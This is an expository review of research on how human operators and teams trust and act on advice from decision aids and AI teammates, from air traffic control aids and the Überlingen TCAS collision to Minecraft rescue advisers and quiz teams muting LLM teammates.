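In a 2022 experiment, recommendations based on machine learning replaced most of the replays. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The aid gave personal advice based on the controller's own habits, group advice based on everyone's solutions, and optimised advice that disregarded their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft safely separated with little detour. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so they built the personal advice from patterns they found in that controller's earlier solutions.

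Controllers did not always agree most with personal advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimised advice than with either of the other kinds, though in one Swedish scenario they agreed with it least. The optimised advice was designed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, where the controllers often reduced the margin.

This margin measures advice distance in a realistic task. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised one generally responded more favourably than those whose usual margin was further from it. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the median controller in the closer group left the recommended margin unchanged, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

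This is compatible with the averaging that Love and colleagues found, because a person who always moves halfway towards the advice will end up further from it when the gap is larger. The researchers would have to compare each change with the original gap to tell whether the controllers also gave distant advice less weight. The evidence is thin, as each group had only seven or nine people. If the researchers compared the groups on all seven measures in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, of which 11 were significant. About four would be significant by chance, and one of the 11 went in the opposite direction.

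Explanations did not reliably make the advice more acceptable. The fullest explanation stated the aid's target margin, which made it easier for controllers to see that they disagreed. Westin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should be to help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance.

The controllers could also accept a recommendation and then adjust its direction by a few degrees. Suppose a controller would have turned an aircraft 25 degrees, the aid recommends 15 and the controller settles on 20. The weight of advice is (20 − 25) ÷ (15 − 25), or 0.5. A log of only acceptances and rejections would not show this compromise.

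Westin warns that personalised aids can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. Matching a person's goals carried the same risk in the search mission. An aid that copies a controller's habits may also copy their mistakes. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested in 2015 that a new aid could begin by matching the controller and gradually introduce better solutions as trust develops, but they did not test this.

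### From one person to a team

All of these experiments measured one person's response to advice, whereas air traffic controllers often work in pairs, with one planning ahead and the other directing the aircraft. Advice distance still applies to teams, but a team may have several first answers. Suppose one member estimates 40, another estimates 50, the aid recommends 60 and the team settles on 50. The weight of advice is 0.5 measured from the first member's answer, 0 from the second's and 0.33 from their average. The team may also have agreed with its second member and ignored the aid.

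Personal advice is also harder to design for a team, because a solution that matches one member's style may conflict with another's. Recommending only the order of the aircraft might partly solve this, since a team might accept that more readily than complete instructions. In one conflict, 15 of the 16 Irish controllers consistently sent the same aircraft through first, but they did not agree on which of the two to steer or how.

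Controllers also hand over traffic to one another, and Westin notes that training is meant to make their working styles more alike so that each can anticipate the other's actions. An aid that had learned each person's habits could work against this. After a handover, it might recommend a solution that suited the incoming controller but undid a plan the outgoing one had just begun.

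## When a human teammate and the aid disagree: a convoy experiment and the Überlingen collision

The air traffic controllers in these experiments considered one recommendation at a time. In an emergency, a colleague and a machine may give opposite advice within seconds of each other. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with a simulated military convoy in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*. They introduced it with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which they attributed partly to a decision to trust a human over an automated source. The cockpit recordings point to a more complicated explanation.

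### A map and an intelligence officer

In an online survey, 126 students at North Carolina State University each had to pick the safest of three routes for a convoy through a hostile city. A map, standing in for the automated aid, showed the sites of past roadside bombs and enemy-held areas. It favoured the route with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory alongside. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, based on information not on the map. Some participants saw the map first, some saw the officer first and others saw both at once.

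After choosing a route, participants rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk. The researchers did not vary risk or workload, so the results compare people who perceived the same task differently.

Participants followed the officer slightly more often than the map, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers give no counts. If everyone chose one of the two recommended routes, even a 74 to 52 split would not have been significant on a standard test. The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate preference for either source.

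Trust showed clearer patterns. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, reports a second analysis of the same 126 people. It estimates how many standard deviations trust rises or falls when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

| Factor | Trust in the officer | Trust in the map |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust people | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| Perceived risk | +0.23 | not significant |
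| Workload | not significant | −0.25 |

People who saw more risk trusted the officer more, and people who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy participants had less attention left to judge whether the map was trustworthy. The workload result is less reliable because answers to the workload questions agreed poorly with one another. One question, for example, was about physical effort, though the task required only a mouse and keyboard.

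The average trust ratings are hard to interpret because the two papers attach the same numbers to different measures. The regression results fit the first paper's labels, which give totals of about 67 for trust in the officer and 31 for trust in the map. The officer questionnaire had 19 questions and the map questionnaire had 11, so the averages per question are roughly 3.5 and 2.8 out of 5. The officer apparently received higher ratings, but the questionnaires asked different things, so the gap may partly reflect their wording.

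Neither paper reports whether participants who trusted the officer more than the map were more likely to take his route. The researchers report only that perceived risk and workload were related to trust but not to the choice of route. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have raised their opinion of the source they had just followed.

Someone who took the officer's route could also have believed everything on the map but thought the officer had more recent information. The map did not explicitly recommend a route, and Pearson and colleagues concede that it was not true automation.

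The experiment built on one by Lyons and Stokes (2012), in which 40 people did the same kind of convoy task. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and found that people relied more on the automated tool when the risk was high. Their finding and Pearson and colleagues' could both be true, although the later paper presents them as contrasting. Lyons and Stokes measured what people chose under different levels of risk, while Pearson and colleagues measured how people felt about the sources when they perceived different levels of risk. Pearson and colleagues also doubted whether the human adviser in the earlier experiment had been consistent from one trial to the next.

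### Fifty seconds over Lake Constance

The official account of the collision is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under the same controller in Zurich, and their paths crossed near Lake Constance.

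Each aircraft carried TCAS II, a traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and first warns the crew with the words "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb" or "descend" that also appears on the crew's instruments. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the system is a decision aid.

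| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Warning: "traffic, traffic" | Warning: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Pilot begins the descent; alert: "climb, climb" | Alert: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb alert; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
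| 30 | Pilot pulls back on the controls and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again, and the descent passes 2,000 feet per minute | |
| 22 | | Alert: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | Alert: "increase climb"; copilot again points out the command | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

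All 71 people died. According to BFU, the two immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending after the alert to climb. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, which the air navigation company had tolerated on quiet nights for years.

The order of events matters for any judgement about trust. The controller began speaking seven seconds before the alert, and the pilot started to descend in the same second the alert sounded. To follow the aid, the crew therefore had to reverse a manoeuvre they had just begun on the controller's instruction, whereas the students had weighed two recommendations side by side.

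Six seconds after the alert, the pilot pulled on the controls, which may have been the start of such a reversal or only a correction to a steep descent. One second later, the controller repeated the instruction. He also said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but it was on the left, as the copilot pointed out. His mistake was a reason to doubt his understanding of the situation, but the crew had less than half a minute to act on it.

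### Why following only one alert defeats the design

When two aircraft with TCAS II are on a collision course, their systems exchange messages by radio so that one issues a command to climb and the other to descend. Controllers take no part in this exchange, and the one on duty in Zurich that night could learn of an alert only if a crew told him.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and have 30 seconds before their paths cross. An aircraft climbing or descending at a steady 1,500 feet per minute changes height by 750 feet in that time. If the first crew gets a "climb" alert and the second gets a "descend" alert, the vertical gap depends on what both crews do.

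| First crew's action | Gap if the second crew descend as told | Gap if the second crew stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, as the alert commands | 1,500 feet | 750 feet |
| Stay level | 750 feet | 0 feet |
| Descend, as the controller instructs | 0 feet | 750 feet |

The controller's instruction to descend would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. It failed because the Boeing's crew followed their own alert and descended too. In this simple case, climbing was at least as safe for the Tupolev as descending, whatever the Boeing's crew did, and much safer if they followed their alert.

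The Tupolev's crew therefore had good reason to climb even if they considered the controller more competent than the aid. They needed to know that the other crew had probably received the opposite command. Most aids in the earlier experiments advised one person, and that person's choice did not affect whether the same advice was good for someone else.

### Trust, rules and training in the Tupolev's cockpit

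The recordings contain little sign that the crew distrusted the equipment. For more than a minute and a half before the first warning, they used its display to work out the Boeing's position and height. They appear to have relied on the aid for information and then overridden its command. This is consistent with Lee and See's idea of specificity, that a person may trust one function of a system more than another.

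The captain's answer to the copilot referred to the controller but gave no opinion of the alert. He may have judged the controller more competent than the aid, believing that radar gave the controller a fuller view. He may also have thought he had a duty to obey. A few words spoken under extreme pressure are not enough to establish his reasons.

The rules gave him some reason to believe he had such a duty. One section of the Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as a principal means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Another section forbade manoeuvres against an alert. BFU lists the poor integration of TCAS into aviation among the systemic causes. It describes the regulations and instructions from international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines as incomplete and partly contradictory.

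Practice also differed between countries. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's analysis of the accident, pilots who learned to use the system in the United States already gave its alerts priority over the controller's instructions. A pilot with that training might have followed the alert to climb even if he trusted the aid no more than the Tupolev's captain did.

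Training may also have contributed. The four Tupolev crew members who discussed the traffic had trained on TCAS between October 2000 and January 2001, about a year and a half before the accident. The Boeing's captain had trained on it in November 2001 and the copilot in April 2002. The Boeing's pilots also regularly rehearsed complete flights in a simulator, which none of the Tupolev's crew had done.

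Authority within the cockpit may also have influenced the crew's response. The copilot who drew attention to the alert had no official duties on that flight, and the man who answered him was the captain and an instructor. Unlike the stars on the artificial teammates in the aircraft game, his rank carried real authority. BFU's evidence cannot show whether the crew would have climbed if the captain had called out the alert.

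### From a disputed recommendation to a duty

In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow an alert even if a controller had told them otherwise. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must now respond at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL), confirms that the duty applies even when an alert contradicts air traffic control.

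According to *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, pilots should respond to a first alert within 5 seconds and to any later one within 2.5 seconds. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over these alerts.

The change also makes compliance a poorer measure of trust, because a pilot who follows the system's advice to climb may trust it or may only be obeying the rule. An override today is also harder to compare with the one in 2002, because the pilot now breaks a clear instruction, knowingly or not.

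Engineers also changed the aid. An older version of the software could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 can detect that one crew is not responding and reverse both commands, so that the crew going the wrong way can continue and the other crew reverses its climb or descent. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first alert and at least 4 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest.

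At Überlingen, the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the alerts, which would have left a 22-second window for a reversal. To avoid the collision, the Boeing's crew would still have had to stop descending and climb in time, and the Tupolev's crew would have had to keep descending.

### How often pilots follow alerts

The most recent detailed official figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They examined 1,176 first alerts lasting at least 8 seconds, from a year of radar data covering the busiest part of European airspace. They could not assess 144 of these because the data did not include the speed limits the alerts had set.

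| Response to the first alert | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% |

(Each column includes only alerts that lasted at least that long.)

The first column overstates the problem. A pilot in level flight who reacts after the permitted 5 seconds and then manoeuvres at the standard rate needs just over 8 seconds to reach the required vertical speed. A pilot who is climbing fast when a "level off" alert sounds also needs time to stop climbing, which may explain part of the fall in opposite responses between 8 and 12 seconds.

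Slow reactions do not fully explain the low compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski applied a second method that allowed for reaction time and limits on acceleration, and the share of pilots who correctly followed commands to climb or descend still never exceeded 33%. However, this method classed about 40% of responses to these commands as weak and only about 5% as opposite, so many pilots who failed the test were at least moving in the right direction.

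Radar can show what an aircraft did but not why. The best official source on pilots' reasons is still EUROCONTROL's 2017 study, which surveyed 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 who had received an alert in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 14.7% recalled at least one that they had not followed or had not followed precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from these answers that pilots fail to follow about 11% of alerts.

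This is far below the radar figures, partly because pilots who respond late or weakly may sincerely remember complying. The survey also asked for the reason, and 131 pilots answered.

| Reason for not following the alert | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saw or avoided the other aircraft | 45.0% |
| Alert ended before the pilot could respond | 15.2% |
| Close to the ground | 10.7% |
| Did not trust the system | 4.6% |
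| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 4.6% |
| Conflicting instruction from a controller | 3.8% |

(Less common reasons make up the rest.)

Only six of the 131 pilots (4.6%) said that they did not trust the system, and five said that they had followed a controller instead. Nearly half said that they had relied on their own eyes. Some of these pilots may also have had doubts, since a pilot who sees an aircraft and ignores the alert has judged that particular alert unnecessary. The 4.6% is therefore probably a minimum for doubt of any kind, but it gives little support to the idea that most overrides express general distrust. EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of these cases potentially legitimate, including those in which the alert was too brief or the ground too close.

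Seeing another aircraft is a weak reason to override an alert. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has cautioned that the aircraft in view may not be the one that caused the alert, and that appearances can mislead, especially at night, according to FlightGlobal. Six seconds before the first warning, the Tupolev's commander had announced that the traffic was in sight. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* adds that crews could read some aircraft manuals as permission to disregard an alert because of what they see.

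Pilots' ability to see other aircraft cannot explain all the poor compliance either. In the survey, 46% of the alerts that pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see, compared with 13.5% of the alerts they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also often responded poorly at high altitude. Above 29,000 feet, only 4 of 28 responses to a climb command were correct after 8 seconds.

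Conflicts between alerts and controllers' instructions are rare but can be dangerous. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet whose crew began to climb in response to their alert, then obeyed a controller who told them to descend. The other aircraft was also descending, in response to its own alert. The controller realised what was happening and told the crew to follow the system, but six seconds later the two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

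In another case, the captain of a Boeing 777 doubted the advice itself. He received an alert to descend while a smaller aircraft was climbing towards his from below. The alert was meant to take the 777 below the other aircraft before they met, but he stayed level because he feared that descending would bring the two closer together. EUROCONTROL attributes his decision to a lack of training. Better knowledge of such crossing manoeuvres might have changed his response without changing his general opinion of the system.

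People can switch off an aid by mistake rather than because they distrust it. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which the system was set to give traffic warnings but no commands. They believe most of these crews chose that setting by mistake.

Airbus offers a function that flies the commanded manoeuvre automatically if the autopilot is on, and otherwise guides the pilot through it on the cockpit display. EUROCONTROL rated this function the most effective of the safeguards it considered. When the autopilot is on, however, a correct response does not show that the pilot trusts the alert, because the autopilot flies the same manoeuvre even if the pilot has not yet decided what to think of it.

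## Advice to whole teams: rescue missions in Minecraft and quiz tournaments

Pilots who get a collision alert have a few seconds to respond and a rule for how to do it, but teams that receive advice in other emergencies seldom have such a rule. A message may go to three people at once, nobody has to answer it, and one person may act on it before another has read it. Researchers recorded how whole teams treated advice under these conditions in a US programme of simulated rescues and in two quiz tournaments.

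### A collapsed building in Minecraft

DARPA, which also funded the triage research, ran a programme called ASIST. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, describes a test of whether software could work out what a team needed and give or withhold advice accordingly.

Teams of three played a version of the video game Minecraft in which they searched a partly collapsed building for injured people and carried them to the right treatment area. The Medic diagnosed and stabilised the victims. The Engineer cleared rubble and knew which rooms might collapse, but moved slowly. The Transporter moved fastest and had a device that detected victims. Two players had to stand close to a critically injured victim before the team could stabilise that person. Each team played two 17-minute missions, each including two minutes for planning.

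Six research groups built software advisers for the study, and some teams had a human adviser or none. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) report in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* that every adviser could follow the players' actions and the markers they placed to show victims or hazards. The software could also use surveys of the players' gaming experience and sense of direction. It did not have the true locations of victims or dangerous rooms, so it had little information about the building beyond what the team had already uncovered. It sent messages to one, two or all three players.

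### Compliance against the clock

Researchers need a rule for scoring whether a team followed such advice. Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues (2022), in *Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment*, planned another DARPA-funded Minecraft rescue and defined compliance as carrying out the AI's instruction within a set time. A computer can apply this rule to thousands of messages without anyone having to guess what a player was thinking.

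The rule can penalise slow players. Suppose an adviser sends a player to a room 60 metres away and allows 20 seconds. A Transporter running at 4 metres per second arrives after 15 seconds and counts as complying. An Engineer moving at 2 metres per second needs 30 seconds and counts as not complying, even if both set off at once and trust the adviser equally. A player may also find rubble in the way, or pass the job to a nearer teammate. When a teammate takes over the job, the team has taken the advice, although the player who received it has not carried it out.

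A time window can also credit the adviser with things players would have done anyway. Medics save victims, so many will save one shortly after a message telling them to, whether or not the message influenced them. Champoux and colleagues planned to give some teams advice only on request, while still counting how often the conditions for a message arose. Those cases could serve as a comparison. If players saved a victim within 30 seconds after 70% of reminders, but did so 60% of the time in the same conditions without one, the reminder would account for only about ten percentage points.

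Some messages contain nothing to comply with. In ASIST's third study, about 30% were praise or encouragement.

The ASIST software let players reply to an adviser by choosing from preset options, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a 2023 technical report on such testbeds. A reply shows at least that the player noticed the message, but a player with no time to act on advice may also have no time to reply.

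### Commands, information and requests

*Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) reports results from a rescue like the one Champoux and colleagues had planned. Teams of three had 15 minutes to save as many victims as possible, and players could switch roles during the mission.

In the first phase, a researcher posing as an AI advised 18 teams. Some messages were commands, such as to go to the library, while others only gave information, such as that nobody had cleared the rubble on the right side of the map. Two people then coded the recordings. They counted any attempt to follow the advice as adherence, even if the player had to change plans on the way. This avoids the problem of the slow Engineer, but it requires coders to judge players' intentions.

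Players followed messages that gave information significantly more often than messages that gave commands. Amresh and colleagues do not report the two rates, but their test on 138 responses implies a moderate difference. If there were equal numbers of each kind of message and only two possible outcomes, the difference would be about as large as that between 68% and 32%.

The researchers suggest that players may not have trusted the adviser enough to follow its commands, but could still accept its information about the map. Most of the players were also experienced at Minecraft and may have preferred their own judgement. Both explanations are plausible, but information is also easier to follow than a command. A player told to go to the library has only one way to comply, whereas a player told that more of the map needs exploring can comply by walking into almost any new room. To separate the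 effect of trust from the effect of how broad the advice was, the researchers would have needed commands and information that pointed to the same action.

In the second phase, a program that applied fixed rules replaced the human. The program either gave advice unprompted when certain conditions arose or gave it only when a player asked. Four teams played repeatedly over four weeks and switched from one arrangement to the other halfway through.

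| | Volunteered advice | Requested advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages per game | 26.4 | 6.8 |
| Share of messages followed | No significant difference (p = 0.22) | |
| Victims saved | No significant difference (p = 0.59) | |

Amresh and colleagues write in their abstract that participants seemed to respond more to volunteered advice, but this is true only of the number of messages they responded to. If players had followed half the messages under both arrangements, they would have followed about 13 per game when advice was volunteered and 3 under the other arrangement. Reliance on volunteered advice would then look four times as high by count, even though the rate was the same.

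Neither figure measures the decision to ask for advice. Asking is already a form of reliance, and players do it before knowing what the advice will be. Players who asked presumably had time for advice and saw a need for it, which could make them more likely to follow it. But they could ask only for whatever guidance the program had available, and it may not have addressed their problem.

Four teams are too few to rule out a real difference. The statistical tests also imply 149 games, but four teams playing the stated 24 games each would have played 96. Amresh and colleagues noticed that several teams stopped changing their strategy about halfway through. They thought their strategy was good enough and blamed imperfect scores on how they had carried it out. Such a team can ignore advice about strategy without forming any view of the adviser.

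### Messages that accompanied worse results

One of the six ASIST advisers, built mainly at the University of Southern California (USC), focused on teamwork and had no model of the rescue. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, tested it with 13 teams. These teams had the worst mission scores of any group and were the worst at completing tasks they had started, but had the best score for collective effort. Even teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser.

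The researchers judged each message by whether the problem that prompted it became less frequent. When a player repeatedly failed to respond to a teammate, the adviser reported this, and unresponsiveness then fell in 12 of 18 missions. If the message had no effect and a fall was as likely as a rise, there would still be about a 12% chance of at least 12 falls. The adviser also picked out teams whose problem was unusually bad, and such problems often ease without help.

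Another message suggested that someone help a player who had at least five unanswered requests. That problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. Pynadath and colleagues suspect that unanswered requests had little to do with the teams' goals, because they were almost unrelated to the teams' scores. Requests may also have piled up as the missions went on. Another possibility is that a report about one player makes clear who should act, while a message asking for "someone" leaves each player free to wait for the others.

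The adviser may not have caused the low mission scores, because the teams it advised had generally done worse on tests of gaming skill before the missions. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, later grouped missions from the study by the words players spoke. Of the 28 missions with this adviser, 13 fell into the three lowest-scoring groups, compared with 5 of the 28 without an adviser. They conclude that stronger teams happened to play without advice. Their grouping is weaker evidence than the skill tests, because players spoke during the missions, when the advice could already have affected them. Two of these researchers had helped to design the adviser.

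Across all six advisers, some kinds of message went with lower scores. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, and the same group's paper on theory of mind (the ability to infer what others think) report these correlations for each team's second mission:

| Content of the message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
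| Information, such as where a victim is waiting | 3.2% | +0.32 |
| Progress of the mission | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Praise or encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| Guesses about what a player thinks or intends | 14.5% | −0.29 |

(The last correlation uses the number of messages, and the others use their share of the mission's total.)

Encouragement may do harm. In one mission, players received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and praise for adapting their behaviour another 11 times, about one message every 18 seconds. Williams and colleagues suggest that these messages may have distracted the teams. If so, players who learned to ignore the adviser were protecting their attention, but they might also have missed a useful message.

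The correlations do not prove that the messages lowered the scores, because a team already in trouble is more likely to receive a message saying that a player seems to need help with a victim. When Williams and colleagues used the share of such messages instead of their number, the correlation shrank to −0.08 and was no longer significant.

The same caution applies to a stranger result. In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) found that the USC adviser's teams placed fewer markers when a larger share of its messages were about markers (a correlation of −0.60). The messages may have irritated players, or the adviser may have sent them to teams that were neglecting markers. Bendell and colleagues ran many such comparisons and acknowledge the risk of false positives.

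### Muting a teammate in a quiz

Players in the rescue could ignore an adviser but apparently could not switch it off. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) let quiz teams switch theirs off. They ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams, who chose their AI teammates from a pool of 16. These systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's best.

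Each team had up to three people and two AIs. Each game had 20 "tossup" questions, which a moderator read aloud with the hardest clues first. Any human or AI could buzz in at any moment. A correct answer earned 10 points and a chance at a three-part bonus question. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team 5 points and barred the whole team from trying that question again. People had to answer immediately, without conferring.

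A team could mute an AI before the game or between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round. Teams muted an AI less when it had recently been accurate, and up to 30% more on subjects that were hard for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

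Muting therefore follows performance, as a measure of trust should. It also depends on how good the human players are. Overall, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong. If each wrong buzz cost 5 points, an average AI buzz was worth 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5, or about 5.6 points. A team that would otherwise average 4 points on the question gains by leaving the AI on, and a team that would average 7 gains by muting it. The two teams can agree exactly on how accurate the AI is. (The sum leaves out the opponents and the bonus question, which would raise the stakes further.)

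Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have with the AIs active throughout. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. The researchers also compared the timing of each mute with the best possible moment, which they worked out with full knowledge of the questions and the AIs' answers. Only 9% of mutes came at that moment, while 73% came later and 18% earlier.

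Gor and colleagues treat late muting as over-reliance, but a team can't know that an AI is unreliable until the AI has made some mistakes. Even a team with perfectly calibrated trust would usually mute late by this standard. Gor and colleagues also report that mutes came 3.4 questions too early on average, which doesn't fit their other figures. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too early on average, but they were a small enough share of all mutes that they would make the overall average only about 1.8 questions early, and the late mutes would reduce that further.

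### Taking an answer from an AI

On the bonus questions, the people conferred and gave a first answer, which did not count. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two AIs, including any they had muted, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, first answers were right 42.6% of the time and final answers 81.4%.

Teams switched to an AI's answer at rates between 28% and 86%. High rates don't necessarily mean high trust, because a wrong bonus answer carried no penalty. A team with no answer of its own should take an AI's answer even if the team thinks that answer has only a 10% chance of being right. When teams had no answer or little confidence in their own, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. A round on an unfamiliar subject could therefore raise adoption without changing anyone's opinion of the AIs.

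A team could still adopt a muted AI's answer a minute later. It might doubt the AI's judgement of when to buzz but value its knowledge, much as the Tupolev's crew used their collision system's display but didn't follow its command. A single trust score for each AI would not separate trust in its timing from trust in its knowledge.

Gor and colleagues calculated two kinds of error:

- Missed help: the team's first answer was wrong, an AI supplied the right one, and the team kept its own. This happened in 3.7% of such opportunities.
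- Misleading help: the team's first answer was right, but the team gave it up when at least one AI was wrong. This happened in 1.5% of cases.

An earlier preprint by Gor and colleagues put the figures at 3.9% and 1.7%. Both versions understate how often teams missed help, because they count only teams that kept their own answer. They leave out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another when the second AI had the right one. When people didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to believe, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time, so these uncounted misses were probably more common than the counted ones.

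### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Teams missed help far more often when one AI repeated their wrong first answer and the other gave the right one. They kept the wrong answer in 60.7% of these cases according to the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and in 64.5% according to the preprint. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence for what one already believes.

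The exact rate is uncertain. The introduction to the published version gives 57.6%, but a chart in its appendix works out to 18 of 25 cases, or 72%, after correcting for percentages printed a hundred times too large. With only about 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. The effect is large by any of these figures, since the chart shows that teams missed help in only 2 of 200 cases when both AIs agreed with each other against the team.

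It is less clear whether this should be called a bias. The 60.7% covers only cases in which the agreement was misleading. The same chart includes 184 cases in which one AI agreed with a team's *correct* first answer and the other AI did not. Across both sets, a team that always kept its first answer when one AI agreed with it would have been right in 184 of 209 cases, or 88%. Players who had seen this work many times had reason to keep doing it.

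Teams sometimes broke this habit. In one round, one of the two AIs gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the text of the question, and switched to the right answer.

The label "under-reliance" also fits poorly here, because whichever answer the team chose, it would be agreeing with one AI and rejecting the other. A team that keeps its wrong answer because an AI supports it has relied on the wrong AI. An experimenter who recorded only the rejected suggestion would mistake this for distrust of AI in general.

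### An unanswered message and a deliberate mute

Muting the AI is much better evidence of what people think of it than leaving a message unanswered. To mute it, someone has to notice the AI, form a view and act on it, and the log records when. A message in the rescue game can go unanswered without any of this, and, as with an ignored recommendation in the aircraft game, there could be several reasons.

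Researchers can easily read too much into a team's silence after advice. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues compared how teams talked before and after each message. For one ASIST adviser, 37.8% of messages went to teams that were already talking the way high-scoring teams do and continued to do so. The researchers suggest that successful teams may dismiss advice. But a successful team's conversation would also have stayed the same if the team was already following the advice, or if it agreed and made a change that didn't affect how it talked.

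Muting the AI is a clear sign of rejection, but it applies to every later tossup, so it doesn't show which answers the team would have accepted. If a team mutes an AI after question 5, nobody learns whether it would have buzzed well on the other 15, and the team has less reason to change its mind. Lee and See made a similar point about automation that people have switched off. The tournaments reduced this problem because players still saw the muted AI's answers on bonus questions.

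Muting also depends on the controls. Gor and colleagues caution that their interface may have inflated the muting rates, and they recommend letting people limit an AI by topic or difficulty. With only an on/off switch, a team that wants help with military history but not music must either accept unwanted help or lose the help it wants. If it mutes the AI, that choice reflects the limited controls as much as the team's opinion of the AI.

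Advice on request falls between the two. A player who never asks gets no advice, just as if they had muted the adviser, but they don't have to decide to mute it. They may distrust the adviser, not need it or have forgotten it is there.

### Whose decision it was

When a team member doesn't follow advice, it may be unclear who rejected it. Suppose an adviser tells the Medic to go to another room, the Medic sets off, and the Engineer calls them back to help with a victim. This would be logged as the Medic not complying, even though the Medic accepted the advice and then gave way to the Engineer, who may never have seen it.

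The quiz results have the same gap. Gor and colleagues recorded one first answer per team, and note that a member could have had the right answer without the team giving it. If two of three players wanted to adopt an AI's correct suggestion and a confident captain overruled them, the data would show only that the team missed the AI's help. Better calibrated trust among the other two would not have prevented this error, because it came from how the team settled disagreements. Muting the AI also silences it for the whole team, whether all three players wanted that or only one insisted. Only a human buzz on a tossup is clearly one person's decision, because the rules forbade discussion.

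Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Amresh and colleagues had coders mark advice that led two or more teammates to discuss it, but did not report how those discussions ended. ASIST kept transcripts of what players said, and Gor and colleagues had video of the tournaments, which one of them used to code the reasons teams gave for changing an answer. Researchers could go back to these transcripts and videos and note who first proposed ignoring the advice, who objected and who made the final decision.

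They would still learn little about a player who said nothing. To learn more, they would need each member's private answer before and after the discussion. A quiz can pause between questions to collect these answers, but a rescue team would have to stop searching.

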